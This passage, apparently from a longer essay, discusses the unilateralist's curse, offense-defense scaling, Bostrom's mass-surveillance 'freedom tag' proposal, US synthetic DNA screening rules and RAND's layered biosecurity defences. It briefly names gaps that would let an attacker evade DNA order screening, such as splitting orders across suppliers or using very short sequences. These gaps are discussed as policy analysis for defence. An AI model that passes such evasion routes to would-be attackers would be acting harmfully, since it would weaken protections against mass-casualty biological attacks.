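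Members of a chosen group could also watch each other. If every major project needed the consent of three members, one dangerous person could do little alone. This would work best if the members had different backgrounds and friends, since people who all passed the same test may share whatever faults it misses. The rule wouldn't stop the whole group from acting together against everyone else. To prevent that, outsiders would need some power the group couldn't take away, such as control over the laboratories it uses.

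### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group with no bad members can do serious harm if each of them is free to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

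The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can carry it out. Some of them will overrate the act and others will underrate it, and the person who overrates it most decides what happens because the doubters can't stop them.

If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly favouring a harmful act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does it is:

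1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 10%, the act happens 10% of the time when one person is capable of it, 41% with five people and over 99% with fifty.

Good motives don't remove the problem, because everyone in the model already wants what is best for all and p measures their mistakes. They don't have to be reckless either, since the model makes them just as likely to underrate the act as to overrate it. A treatment that made people more altruistic but no wiser would leave these figures unchanged.

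Better judgement would help, but a growing number of capable people could cancel the gain. If enhancement reduced each person's chance of error from 10% to 1% but raised the number of capable people from five to fifty, the harmful act would still happen about 39% of the time. The risk would be lower if enhanced people tended to make the same mistakes, as copies of an upload might. If they always agreed, fifty people with a 10% chance of error would do the harmful act only 10% of the time.

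Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The simplest remedy is for people to talk before acting, so that they can correct each other's errors. If they still disagree, they could vote and respect the result. When five people each have a 10% chance of favouring a harmful act, a majority will favour it less than 1% of the time.

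Requiring all five people to agree would protect even better against harmful acts, but it would also block more good ones. If each person had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good act, at least one would block it 41% of the time. That might be acceptable for irreversible acts, such as releasing an engineered organism, but it would be a poor way to make everyday decisions.

People who can't consult each other can still allow for the curse. In one of the paper's examples, someone who knows that three others could also act should go ahead only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues similarly that whether the curse applies depends on how agents reason.

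Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves as a group. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. Such a pause seems less likely to hold among thousands of people with private automated laboratories, some of whom nobody else knows about.

### Why acting alone is sometimes good

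Bostrom and colleagues recognise that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless. He would probably have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents and followed the result.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that in most areas the benefits of acting alone are far larger than the costs, and cites Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as examples of people who did good this way. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general rule against acting alone would add to it. Some areas, such as weapons technology, do need particular caution according to the essay, but the dangers there are widely understood and altruists who act alone are at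 most a minor factor.

One commenter replies that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because technology has given individuals more power to do things that nobody can reverse. This seems right, since a bad mistake by Schindler or Tubman would have harmed a limited number of people, while a mistaken release of a contagious virus could harm everyone. A rule against acting alone should therefore apply mainly to acts with very large and irreversible effects. It should not discourage an employee who suspects a colleague of planning an attack from calling the police, since such reports are one of the checks a group depends on.

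### When equal power protects people

If everyone had similar abilities, people could protect themselves by threatening to retaliate or by blocking attacks. The threat of retaliation deters attackers who have something to lose and whom others could identify. Bostrom points out that this threat would fail against the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves, even if every attacker was certain to be caught.

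Benson-Tilsen argues that a stronger moral majority could restrain the few who deviate, which assumes that the majority's extra ability would be enough to stop attacks. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines when defence succeeds in this way by looking at what changes as both sides invest more.

In one of their models, an attacker and a defender search separately for flaws in software, and the attacker can use only those that the defender hasn't yet found and fixed. When both search very little, the attacker finds hardly any. As both search more, the attacker at first finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly all the flaws, which leaves the attacker almost none to use.

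Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in its front line, where an invader can concentrate its forces and break through. With enough soldiers, the defender can hold the whole line.

Missile defence is probably an exception. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a defender can't surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. So if both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many of the attacker's get through.

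The table applies their formulas to software with ten flaws and to a defender who fires one interceptor at each missile, with a 90% chance of hitting it. One unit of effort finds one flaw or launches one missile or interceptor.

| Effort by each side | Usable flaws left to the attacker, on average | Missiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
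| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. In the software model, defenders win because the number of flaws is limited, but nobody knows how many dangerous pathogens are possible, and a vaccine usually protects against only one or a few of them. If defence depended on vaccines alone, more biological skill on both sides could favour attackers for a long time. Filtering indoor air would be more like defending the whole front line, because a society could realistically protect most of its buildings.

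*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports a RAND team's conclusion that biology currently favours attackers. The only advantage it identifies for defenders is better access to money, equipment and open science. Cheaper biotechnology and AI could reduce that advantage, and giving everyone the same abilities might remove much of it.

The damage done by a single successful attack also matters. In the table, when both sides have found nine of the ten flaws, there is still a 90% chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. A bank can survive an occasional theft and repair the flaw afterwards, but civilisation might not survive an occasional plague.

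The formula behind the unilateralist's curse works in the defenders' favour when any one of them can stop an attack. If fifty people each have a 10% chance of noticing a plot and reporting it in time, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and public obedience, so many people get a chance to resist. A biologist working alone gives almost nobody that chance, so equal power protects much better against tyranny than against a home-made plague.

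*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* warns against treating any technology as naturally defensive. Missile defences, for example, can make war more likely, and in the essay's words, "peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation". This is a good warning about rival states, which can negotiate and misread each other's plans, but it applies less to a person who wants everyone dead. The essay accepts that biotechnology is partly a special case.

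### Watching everyone

Bostrom argues that a world where mass destruction was easy would need extremely effective preventive policing, because deterrence and character reform would not stop every attacker. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause such destruction and would not be deterred by any punishment. That is more than 8,000 people worldwide, and states would have to catch practically all of them while they were still preparing.

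He describes an extreme system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI systems analyse the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send the police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI systems and people monitor the officers. If the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

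False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million people, or about a thousand for every real attacker if there were 8,000 attackers. That might be tolerable if an officer only asked each person a question, but it would be much worse if the state locked them up on suspicion. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

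Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use a newly published laboratory result to cause mass destruction. States might then need a surveillance system within days, but building one would take years. He suggests that they could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that its existence would make oppression more likely.

National policing would not be enough if one release could kill billions, because one country that refused to watch its citizens would put every other country at risk. Bostrom therefore thinks such a danger would also require global governance strong enough to make every state comply. He notes that a dominant superpower could, in theory, impose this on all the others.

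Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. A world government that fell under the control of a harmful ideology might last indefinitely, because nobody could show that another system worked better. He claims only that the possibility of easy mass destruction is an extra reason to develop such powers, not that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

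The people in charge of the system would themselves be a chosen few with enormous power. Having officers watch each other may prevent petty abuses, but it doesn't constrain whoever gives the orders. And if Ćirković's earlier suggestion is right that totalitarianism creates people who want mass destruction, an oppressive surveillance state would also produce more of the people it was built to stop.

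Surveillance may also work badly on enhanced people. An officer could watch every movement of a much more intelligent biologist without understanding what her experiment was for. Most of her planning would happen in her head. The watchers would need to be about as capable as she was, or use AI that was, so somebody would have to trust the watchers' judgement or the AI's.

### A less intrusive answer

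In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Nielsen agrees that Bostrom's question is important but wants an answer that keeps most of the benefits of a liberal society. He proposes a contrasting Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses. For most of his life he assumed the world was friendly, but he now has doubts.

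Nielsen also points out that the danger depends on more than the laws of physics. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. So a society could become less vulnerable by changing its surroundings, without watching everyone.

He thinks markets provide too little safety, because a company that makes the world safer gets only a small part of the benefit. As one remedy, he considers taxing AI companies for the harm they cause. He also sketches the idea of "provably beneficial surveillance". To answer the worry about tyranny, a proof would have to cover the people who could change the system as well as the software they use, and covering the people seems much harder.

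### Controls on synthetic DNA

Bostrom says narrower measures could partly protect against some dangers. States could check the staff of certain laboratories, require licences for amateur biology, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. These measures would affect far fewer people than a universal tag, but would not help against a weapon made from materials as common as glass, metal and batteries.

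The United States took a step in this direction on 5 November 2026 with a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

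Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but said it had gaps. It doesn't cover very short sequences, and someone might avoid detection by splitting an order among several suppliers. It also applies only to people with federal funding, who are presumably not the most likely attackers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it leaves many existing machines in use and that people can modify DNA without ordering it.

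NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends that Congress extend the rules to everyone. Big Think describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening, with audits and large fines. Attackers could still order DNA from abroad, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

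*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, someone who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of being caught. Someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid that risk, so another target is to keep attackers from finding out.

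### Several layers at once

No single barrier is likely to stop everyone. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a report from the research organisation RAND that proposes nine overlapping defences. The report covers only attacks at least about ten times as serious as the COVID-19 pandemic, and focuses on preventing a release.

The RAND analysts divide potential attackers into six types, from individuals with few resources to states nearly as advanced as the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training. It would rarely stop a state, which has its own laboratories, but states are easier to deter. AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies could also share warning signs that look harmless on their own.

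Even weak layers can be effective together. If each of the nine layers stopped only 30% of attempts, and their failures were independent, about 4% of attempts would get through. If 10,000 people each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilisation without these layers, adding them would raise the median survival time from about 700 years to about 17,000.

An enhanced attacker could make several layers fail at once. Someone who needed no advice from an AI model, could design unfamiliar sequences, and knew how to look like an ordinary researcher might easily pass six of the nine layers. The other three together would let about 34% through, and the median time would be only about 2,000 years.

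The layers also have drawbacks. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, says that the biological data most open to misuse should be available mainly to legitimate scientists. Such restrictions could slow medical research. The hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be less effective if the United States acted alone.

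In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) put more weight on what happens after prevention fails. Besides stricter DNA screening and safety rules for laboratories that run experiments remotely, they propose a national system to detect new diseases early by testing wastewater and sequencing whatever genetic material is in a sample. They also want better ways to tell whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and standing arrangements for developing treatments quickly.

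They hope that attackers who expect to fail won't try. Some members of the apocalyptic residual would try anyway, but early detection could still save many of their victims. It would also help against accidents, and it would require monitoring for diseases rather than tracking everyone. Its weakness is the delay that Sotos stresses, because people are already infected by the time a disease is found in wastewater.
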